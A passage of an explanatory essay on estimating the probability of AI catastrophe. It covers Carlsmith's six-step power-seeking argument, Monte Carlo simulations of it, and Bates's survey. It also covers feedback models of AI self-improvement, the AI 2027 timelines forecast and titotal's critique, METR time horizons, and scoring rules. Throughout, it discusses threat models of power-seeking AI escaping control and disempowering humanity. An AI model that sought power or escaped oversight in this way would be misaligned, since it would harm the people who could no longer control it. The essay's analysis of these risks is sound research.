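Multiplying the six probabilities is valid, however closely the steps are linked, as long as the forecaster estimates each one assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. This is hard to do. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ever overpowering humanity might enter 10% for step 5. But the estimate for that step should assume that powerful planning systems exist, that aligning them has proved difficult, and that they have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Under those conditions, 10% could be far too low. Carlsmith lists this mistake among the biases that can affect multi-step arguments.

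The six steps also describe only one route. Carlsmith treats his result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives in step 2 were weak. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, because his argument is about systems that escape human control. If four other independent routes also had a 5% chance each, the probability that at least one of the five led to catastrophe would be about 23%.

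The number of steps matters too, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If someone never goes above 90%, ten steps give a combined probability of at most 35%, and twenty give at most 12%, even if every step is practically guaranteed. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A critic could use it to make almost any forecast look absurd by splitting the event into more steps.

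Using fewer steps can hide the fact that several things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps: people can build planning systems (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). The product is also about 5%, but this is only a weak check on the first result, because he already had the longer version in mind and deliberately kept his answers consistent.

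A forecaster can list the things that must happen for a catastrophe or the things that must go right to avoid one. If catastrophe requires six things that each have a 60% chance, its probability is about 5%, but if survival requires six such things, the probability of catastrophe is about 95%. Nate Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right, partly because many groups are building AI and any one of them could cause a disaster. Others reply that humanity got through earlier dangers by responding to problems as they arose, without meeting a list of conditions. Forecasters therefore need to justify their choice of list, which can matter more than any of the probabilities.

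### Turning the steps into a simulation

In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model with about 150 components. The model is an influence diagram, in which each node represents a quantity and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. The user sets the six probabilities with sliders, and the model multiplies them.

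The user can also load the answers of researchers whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report. Their totals have a median of about 9% but vary enormously. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem.

Another part of the diagram covers considerations outside the six steps, such as how often past predictions of extinction or of revolutionary technology have been right. The user turns these into a second estimate, and the model takes a weighted average of the two. Someone who gets 5% from the steps and 1% from the outside considerations, and trusts the steps three times as much, ends up with 4%. The weights depend on the user's judgment as much as the slider settings do.

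A modeller can also replace each probability with a range. In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer draws a random value from the range for each step, multiplies the six values, and repeats this thousands of times. The MTAIR team based the width of the ranges on how much the reviewers disagreed. With the ranges centred on the reviewers' median answers, about 10% of the results were above 17%, and about 5% were above 27%.

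The team then returned to Carlsmith's six inputs and gradually widened the range around each. The median total fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changed. A reader who looked only at the median would conclude that the world is safer when people know less about AI, which the team rightly considers an illusion.

This test widened every range together, so it couldn't show which step mattered most. The formula doesn't show this either, because halving any of the six inputs halves the total. The steps that deserve the most research are therefore those whose plausible values vary most and where research could narrow the range.

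Participants in a workshop on the model found problems that sampling could not reveal. Some imagined AI systems gaining power gradually by legal means, or through quiet manipulation and economic pressure, and a trillion dollars of damage wasn't a natural stage in those scenarios. Participants noticed that step 3 can be true in a world that also contains well-behaved AI systems. If those systems helped defend people, steps 4 and 5 would become less likely. Anyone who estimates these steps has to average over all such worlds, which is hard to do with a slider.

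### Why the mean and the median come apart

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the evidence makes it equally likely that each step's probability is 10% or 90%. If the steps are unrelated, the four possible combinations are equally likely and give overall probabilities of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25% and their median is 9%. One low value is enough to make the overall probability small, because a high value for the other step can't raise it.

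To see which number is the probability of the catastrophe, imagine four urns of 100 balls each, of which 1, 9, 9 and 81 are black. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, the chance that it is black is 25%, because 100 of the 400 balls are black. Most of that chance comes from the fourth urn, since at most 9% of the balls in each of the others are black.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Bates, applies this kind of reasoning to a version of Carlsmith's model. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents estimated the probability of each step assuming that someone eventually builds an AGI, with no deadline, so the results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5% by 2070. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly,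 the average was 23.2%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one multiplied a randomly chosen respondent's answer to the first question by another's answer to the second, and so on. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results, which is the 5,000th root of their product. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that if we don't, we may be in much more danger than we thought.

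The method comes from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of aliens when the galaxy has so many stars. It suits that question well because the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to whether there are any. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy had ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. With AI, though, the quantity that varies between simulations is already a probability, and the average of the possible probabilities is the probability of the catastrophe. In the urn example the geometric mean is 9%, and anyone who offered bets at that price would lose money.

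So 1.6% is not a good estimate of the risk implied by the survey. Forecasters sometimes combine several people's opinions with a geometric average, usually of the odds, but each of the 5,000 estimates that Bates averaged mixes answers from different people and so isn't anyone's actual opinion. Bates accepts that it's debatable whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and cares more about the spread of results than about any single figure.

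The simulations also assume that the steps are unrelated. In the urn example, suppose that the two steps always go together, so that both have a probability of 10% or both have a probability of 90%. The possible totals are then 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. The general rule for two uncertain probabilities x and y is:

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

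The covariance is positive when x and y tend to be high together. In this example it is 0.16, which is the entire difference between 25% and 41%. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated, and says that fixing this would take a better statistician.

The survey also shows how much an argument that considers only one route to catastrophe can leave out. One of its steps is that nobody deliberately orders the AGI to do something catastrophic. Respondents gave this an average probability of 62.5%, which implies a 37.5% chance that somebody does. The 18.7% figure excludes those cases because Bates was asking only about AI that is out of control, but an estimate of the total risk from AGI would need to include them.

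The distinction between low-risk and high-risk worlds is still useful, because if researchers could find out which kind they were in, they would know whether to spend heavily on safety or spend the money elsewhere. Bates found that answers about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI contributed most to the difference between high and low totals. On average, all respondents put the chance that such an AI would go on to disempower humanity at 57%, while the experts put it at 76%. The experts differed much less from the rest on most of the other steps. Bates thinks most of the safety work that was worth paying for before would still be worth paying for even at 1.6%.

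### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

The uncertainty in these simulations is about the inputs. The argument itself may also be wrong, because of a structural error, a missing route, or a slip in the arithmetic. In 2008 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

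Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is all that a model can provide.

Suppose a model gives a disaster a probability of one in a billion. If there is a 0.1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 0.1% chance of the disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. This is a thousand times larger than the model's own figure, so refining the model would be a waste of effort, and the scientists should look for mistakes in the reasoning instead.

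Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. If there were a one in a million chance that the argument was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, the overall probability would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰. A number as small as Mangano's is therefore mainly evidence that the danger is negligible if the physics is right.

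The collider can be perfectly safe even if an argument for its safety is wrong. A second argument that doesn't depend on the first makes the case for safety stronger. Physicists note that cosmic rays have struck planets and stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and they share no assumptions, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

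For AI, the formula changes the estimate less dramatically and can raise or lower it. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's 5% but sees a 30% chance that his whole approach is misguided. If she'd put the risk at 1% in that case, her overall estimate is 3.8%. If she'd put it at 20%, because she thinks he may have missed the worst dangers, it is 9.5%. The formula doesn't help her choose between 1% and 20%, but it does show that someone who reports a one in a million chance of AI catastrophe has to be extraordinarily sure of the argument, unlike someone who reports 5%.

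### Catastrophes nobody has imagined

Setting aside some probability for error allows for dangers that a model has missed, but it doesn't identify them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for finding them. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that no one has imagined yet. The aim is to keep moving events out of the last group by describing them, and then to estimate how likely they are and how much damage they would do.

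They start from the compound Poisson process, which insurers use for losses that arrive at random:

total loss by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, disasters arrive at a constant average rate, however long it has been since the last one, and the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many there have been. The expected total loss is then the average number of disasters per year, times the average loss from each, times the number of years.

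Suppose one kind of AI-assisted attack on the power grid would happen once in 200 years on average and cost $400 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, although nothing would happen in 95% of decades. An analyst with 30 years of records would have an 86% chance of finding no such attack, and would then estimate the rate as zero. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term "the Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst possible one.

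In their model, an analyst who does no systematic speculation but has a one in four chance of thinking of the attack anyway will on average underestimate the expected loss by three quarters, or $1.5 billion a year. This result depends on the large assumption that people who do speculate estimate the loss correctly on average.

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. Under a federal programme, they receive a description of an attack that has never happened and estimate what it would cost them. In one example, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The description includes the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind, so an insurer can look up which of its customers are there and add up the damage.

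Carpenter and colleagues suggest that an agency should write equally detailed scenarios for AI, such as a terrorist who uses it to design a chemical weapon. A separate group of underwriters would estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The agency would then combine their estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and write another scenario. It would continue as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeded its cost.

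Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers apart from the underwriters because people who have just invented a vivid disaster may find it too believable. The underwriters have no stake in the story and can judge it nearly impossible. The procedure could reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. But if both groups share the same fear or complacency, separating them won't help.

In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate what the bomb would cost, which is easier than estimating how likely it is. They can look up the buildings around a street corner in Atlanta, but they have no similar source for how often terrorists will use AI to make weapons. Underwriters can improve their estimates of car accidents because claims keep arriving, but they get no such feedback on a scenario that never happens. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but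 assume that those errors average out to zero.

The probability that a bomb goes off at a particular corner at a particular minute is almost zero, so a scenario that detailed is useful only as a representative of many similar attacks. An agency that adds up the risk from its scenarios has to decide how many possible attacks each one represents and make sure it counts no attack twice.

The compound Poisson model adds up losses from a series of events, so it fits disasters that society survives better than it fits extinction. Extinction can happen only once, so the relevant quantity is the probability that it happens by a given date. That probability is 1 − e^(−rate × years) if the rate stays constant, which it probably won't for AI. The basic model also leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as a gradual loss of control over AI.

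More rounds of speculation would never reveal how much danger remains in the scenarios nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that people who speculate systematically might become overconfident and underestimate that danger, whereas someone who had never tried might assume it was very large. But a scenario can still be useful when nobody can agree on its probability. If the chemical weapon scenario includes a moment when someone could have stopped the terrorist, such as when he asks the AI for a recipe, a company can start watching for that request.

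## Simulating AI progress and seeing which assumptions drive the answer

The first step in Carlsmith's argument, that people can build powerful planning systems by 2070, depends on how fast AI improves. Some researchers estimate this with a simulation that starts from today's systems, applies rules for how they improve, and produces a date, or a range of dates, for when they reach a given capability. That date can affect an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but it isn't one itself, since a very capable system could be safe. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of the risk by 2100 are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Ignoring the cases in between, someone who accepted these medians would put the overall risk at 3.6% if they gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and at 6.8% if they gave it a 60% chance.

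### The feedback equation

AI companies already use their systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation. If better systems make this research faster, progress could feed on itself. The simplest equation for the idea is:

dA/dt = k·A^(1+β)

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the basic pace, and β (beta) is the strength of self-improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k·A^β. When β is zero, the growth rate is constant, and capability grows like savings at a fixed interest rate. When β is above zero, the growth rate rises with capability. Each doubling of capability raises it by 7% if β is 0.1, and by 23% if β is 0.3.

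Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, always by the same fraction. Suppose the first takes a year and every later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor. However many doublings there are, they will never take more than ten years in total, so capability passes every finite level within ten years. In general, A becomes infinite at:

time = 1 / (β × initial growth rate)

The table starts capability at 1, with an initial growth rate of 0.5 a year.

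| β | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 12 | 148 | Never |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 2.9 | 18 | 1,024 | 20 years |
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 3.3 | 102 | – | 6.7 years |

After one year the highest and lowest values differ by only 4%, and nobody can measure AI capability that precisely. Two modellers could therefore agree about everything observed so far and still disagree about whether capability explodes in seven years or never does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a more detailed model. Progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and it can be very fast without amplifying itself, for instance when k is large and β is zero.

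No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before that date. It has no term for the supply of chips and electricity, the time an experiment takes to run, or the data that systems learn from. It also has no upper limit, although no amount of intelligence can more than double the speed of a program that already uses a chip at half its theoretical efficiency.

β can also be zero or negative. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, and World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that an explosion happens only if self-improvement outweighs these diminishing returns. In the equation, β is the effect of self-improvement minus the effect of diminishing returns. It can change over time, so a few years of acceleration wouldn't guarantee more.

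### How the AI 2027 forecast works

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and governments' actions determine whether it then kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. None of the forecasters considered 2027 the median date for superintelligence, but they thought it was plausible and published a simulation to support this.

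*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes a simulation that estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The forecast is a scenario projection in Lorenz's terms, because it assumes that no government slows AI down and that no war or pandemic interrupts the work.

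Their first method extends a trend reported by METR, which tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the best public system had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They then had to choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Lifland chose ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs.

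They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, a 45% chance to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance to each taking 10% more. For all three curves, the simulation also speeds up research as AI gets better at helping with it.

The second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and estimates when AI will match the best humans on them. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and a real engineer's job. Lifland's central estimates, at the 2024 pace of progress, included 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, and 5.5 for unforeseen difficulties. Both methods use Monte Carlo sampling, like the simulations of Carlsmith's steps.

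| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | Three professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Time horizons, revised May 2025 | 2029 | – | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 | – | – |

The ranges around the medians are very wide. Lifland's 80% range for the second method ran from 2025 to beyond 2050 in April, and from 2026 to 2095 after the revision.

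### A curve that ignores its starting point

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, examined the code and objected most strongly to the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. This curve is the feedback equation with β at about 0.15, but Lifland and Jurkovic justified it differently, arguing that an AI that can do a month's work needs few extra skills to do two months' work. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

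Before accounting for any speed-up from AI research, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches Lifland's ten years after 37 months. Starting at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it takes just under 45 months. With a constant doubling time, the same change would add 13 years. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the actual simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

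So in the runs that used this curve, the horizon METR had already measured for AI barely affected the date. The date depended mainly on the first doubling time, which Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's data, and on the 10%, which they chose themselves. They used the same 10% in every run, so the published ranges left out the uncertainty in one of the model's most influential numbers.

titotal found problems with the data as well. METR's record had only 11 points, while the model had at least six adjustable inputs. titotal fitted two curves with three inputs each to those points, and both matched them closely. One became infinite by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. The next table shows six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust. titotal endorses none of them and doesn't consider them equally likely.

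| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The doubling time of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, as in a fit to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The doubling time since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
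| Progress levels off at about ten hours | Never | Never |

The mid-2026 dates have passed without a superhuman coder, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The other four curves are still possible. This is a practical example of structural error, because the choice of equation affects the answer more than most of the inputs do.

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used the fit. It used date ranges that each forecaster had chosen, and Jurkovic's range peaked before the fitted curve's 80% range began. Lifland replied that the fit had informed their judgement and that forecasters should adjust for what the data leave out. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but readers who saw the fitted curve could easily have thought it produced the result.

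### The reply and the revisions

Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding mistakes, and withdrew one of the arguments for the accelerating curve. He agreed that a graph the team had shared did not closely represent the model. He also conceded that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. His revised models still put the chance of a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027 at about 25% to 40%.

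One of the errors was in the code that estimates how much AI speeds up research. Lifland and Jurkovic explain that if AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the speedup halfway should be 1.87. The code gave 3.06. Correcting the error moved the median by about nine months.

titotal had noticed a symptom of this by running the model backwards. It implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the benefit from AI assistance was between 3% and 30%. The team later traced most of the discrepancy to the slip. In the corrected version the accelerating curve also matched past time horizons much better, while the one with a constant doubling time matched them worse. They admitted that the better match was luck, because they hadn't tested the model against the past before publishing it.

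The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish such a model. Lifland called it the "least bad" one available and challenged critics to build a better one. In the comments on titotal's critique, Ben West asked which less shoddy model he was supposed to base his decisions on. A reader, JWS, answered that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. titotal recommended plans that would work under almost any timeline. Lifland largely agreed, but said it is hard to make such plans without some idea of how likely each timeline is.

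Lifland is right that someone choosing between a three-year and a fifteen-year research project needs a view on timing, but even the least bad model may deserve very little weight. AI 2027's model showed that a few defensible assumptions lead to a forecast of 2027, but it gave little reason to prefer them to the ones that lead to 2035.

The team published a replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in December 2025. It has three stages:

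1. AI takes over all of a company's coding.
2. AI develops "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. AI improves itself without human help, as far as computing power and the supply of new ideas allow.

The new model accounts for a slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which the old one treated more crudely. In some runs, the third stage takes AI from the best human researcher's level to superintelligence in months. In others, progress stalls until someone builds more computers. The outcome depends largely on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Only some of the inputs come from data, and the team describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

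The old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted 2032. Most of the difference came from modeling more carefully how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. AI Futures Project says these changes to the model moved its views more than all the new evidence of the previous eight months. The next redesign will therefore probably move the date by years too, in either direction.

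Other models' forecasts have changed because of new data. Tom Davidson's 2023 simulation forecast roughly human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and software then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Lifland has graded his earlier forecasts informally. In April 2025 his model gave December 2028, but he forecast 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found, and by that December he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a similar adjustment to the new model, moving his median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the team, intuitively expected an earlier date than the model gave, but mostly went with the model. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, close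 to the 4.5 months in the original forecast.

### How the data window changes the date

Anyone who extends a trend must choose a starting point. In January 2026 METR replaced its set of test tasks and recalculated every system's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes at 50% success. Five doublings would bring that to about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. The table shows how long five doublings take, depending on which years of METR's record the modeller uses. The last column starts instead from Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success, which was 27 minutes on the older tasks, and assumes that it doubles at the same rate.

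| Trend fitted since | Doubling time | Years to 167 hours at 50% success | Years to 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 2.7 | 4.6 |

So the same record can put a one-month horizon in early 2027 or mid-2030, depending on the window used to fit the trend. The long window includes more systems and is less likely to mistake a lucky year for a trend, but the short one is better if something has really changed, such as how companies train their systems. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new figures, notes that the first sign of faster growth rested on six data points. It predicts that the fast trend will last only until reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets, probably in 2026 or 2027.

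The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. METR (2026) found a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days with the new tasks and 165 days with the old ones. This is partly because, with no change to the systems themselves, two versions of GPT-4, an early system in that period, scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher.

Later measurements have mostly supported the faster trend. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. The following month it corrected its statistical method, which lowered recent results by up to 20% and left Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A 20% cut delays the fast trend by only about a month, so the correction changes the forecast much less than the choice of window does. METR then evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about four months after the release of Opus 4.5, and reported a horizon of at least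 16 hours. The slow trend predicts about 8 hours by then and the fast one about 14.

But METR warned in May 2026 that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its progress report for February 2026. A system that can do nearly all of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. The forecasts that matter most for catastrophic risk concern tasks of months or years, and nobody has tested AI on a set of such tasks. The trend may well continue that far, but METR's data can't yet show whether it does.

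### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI progress could be fast just because companies have been hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year, so its speed alone doesn't show what is causing it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

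They track the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. In their basic model, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people improve the software. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in efficiency increases the speed of further improvement by more than 1%. Applied to software efficiency, this is the condition that β is above zero. To test it, they multiply three quantities and check whether the product exceeds 1:

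- **The return to research.** Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the researchers and chips that went into improving it, so they set this to 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, and almost nobody has measured it.

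The product exceeds 1 if the third quantity is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

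The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of how fast software efficiency grows. It uses an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but the paper's own review of the evidence includes others. The next table shows the formula's results for four of those estimates, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
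| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the answer changes from no to yes. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain averages only about 4% per point, which is below the threshold in every row. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making engineers twice as fast doesn't double research output. However, the average over 16 points may understate the most recent gains.

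Even if AI does accelerate its own development, the acceleration might not last. Suppose that training a system requires two processes that each use 50 days of computing, and AI cuts one of them to half a day. The total falls from 100 days to 50.5, but eliminating the rest of that process would save only another half a day. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that helps with research to a robot picking apples, because observers keep reporting that AI finds only the low-hanging fruit.

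METR tested something like this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI systems the highly optimised program and let them spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. This is evidence of diminishing returns on one heavily optimised problem, but it doesn't show how AI would do on newer problems where people have left more improvements to find.

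Acceleration could also remain narrow. AI may improve rapidly at mathematics and optimising software, because computers can check the results quickly, but slowly at work that is harder to check. These dates therefore provide limited evidence about catastrophe, since an AI takeover would probably require strategy and persuasion as well as code, and a superhuman coder might have no special talent for either. However, a narrow system might discover methods that make AI better at everything.

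### What the models have settled

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. The models show that an explosion does not necessarily follow. If each improvement makes the next one harder by more than it makes the machines better, progress slows even without human involvement. With strong enough feedback, progress accelerates even though ideas get harder to find. Anyone who expects an explosion, or rules one out because ideas get harder to find, therefore needs evidence about the size of both effects.

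The models have so far made people's assumptions about the size of the effects explicit without settling which are right. Lifland's 45% for an accelerating curve was still a judgement after he put it into the code, but titotal could then find it, show what it did to the date, and argue about it. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind the September paper, had described its estimates in a July note for METR (2026) as "very loose" and a first draft. They didn't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

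Some of the missing numbers are available only inside AI companies, including what share of research spending goes on running AI systems and how much progress depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power, then compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they also propose surveying research managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, adding many automated researchers wouldn't achieve much either until the companies had more chips.

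## Testing the numbers when the catastrophe has never happened

A forecast that a superhuman coder will arrive by the end of 2030 should be easy to check once that date passes. A P(doom) of 5% for 2100 can't be checked this way, so people deciding whether to trust it often look at the forecaster's record on other questions. This works well for elections and wars, but it is much less clear that a good record on those shows whether someone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a one in a million risk.

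### How scores work

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen one time in ten. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful, because if one river in ten floods each year, someone who says 10% for every river is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which rivers are more likely to flood.

Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling the cases apart. Two such rules are the Brier score, which is the squared error that Tetlock and colleagues used, and the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better under both rules.

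| Forecast of a flood | Brier, no flood | Brier, flood | Logarithmic, no flood | Logarithmic, flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Suppose ten of 100 rivers flood. A forecaster who gave every river a 10% chance of flooding has a total Brier score of 9.0, while one who gave every river 1% has 9.8. Their total logarithmic scores are 32.5 and 47.0. Lower is better under both rules, and forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. But if there is only one river and it doesn't flood, the forecaster who said 1% has the better score, even if 10% was right.

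### The case against using the numbers in policy

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of P(doom). They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI because a number looks as if it came from a sound method.

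Narayanan and Kapoor find no usable reference class for AI catastrophe. People have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. These comparisons provide little evidence about the main sources of uncertainty, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgement, even in car insurance. But an insurer who picks a different set of past accidents might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, while estimates of AI risk differ by factors of a hundred or more.

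They also find no adequate theory for AI, whereas they accept a probability for a catastrophic asteroid impact even though nobody has seen one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The closest equivalent for AI assumes that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain, and it doesn't address whether people could control such a system.

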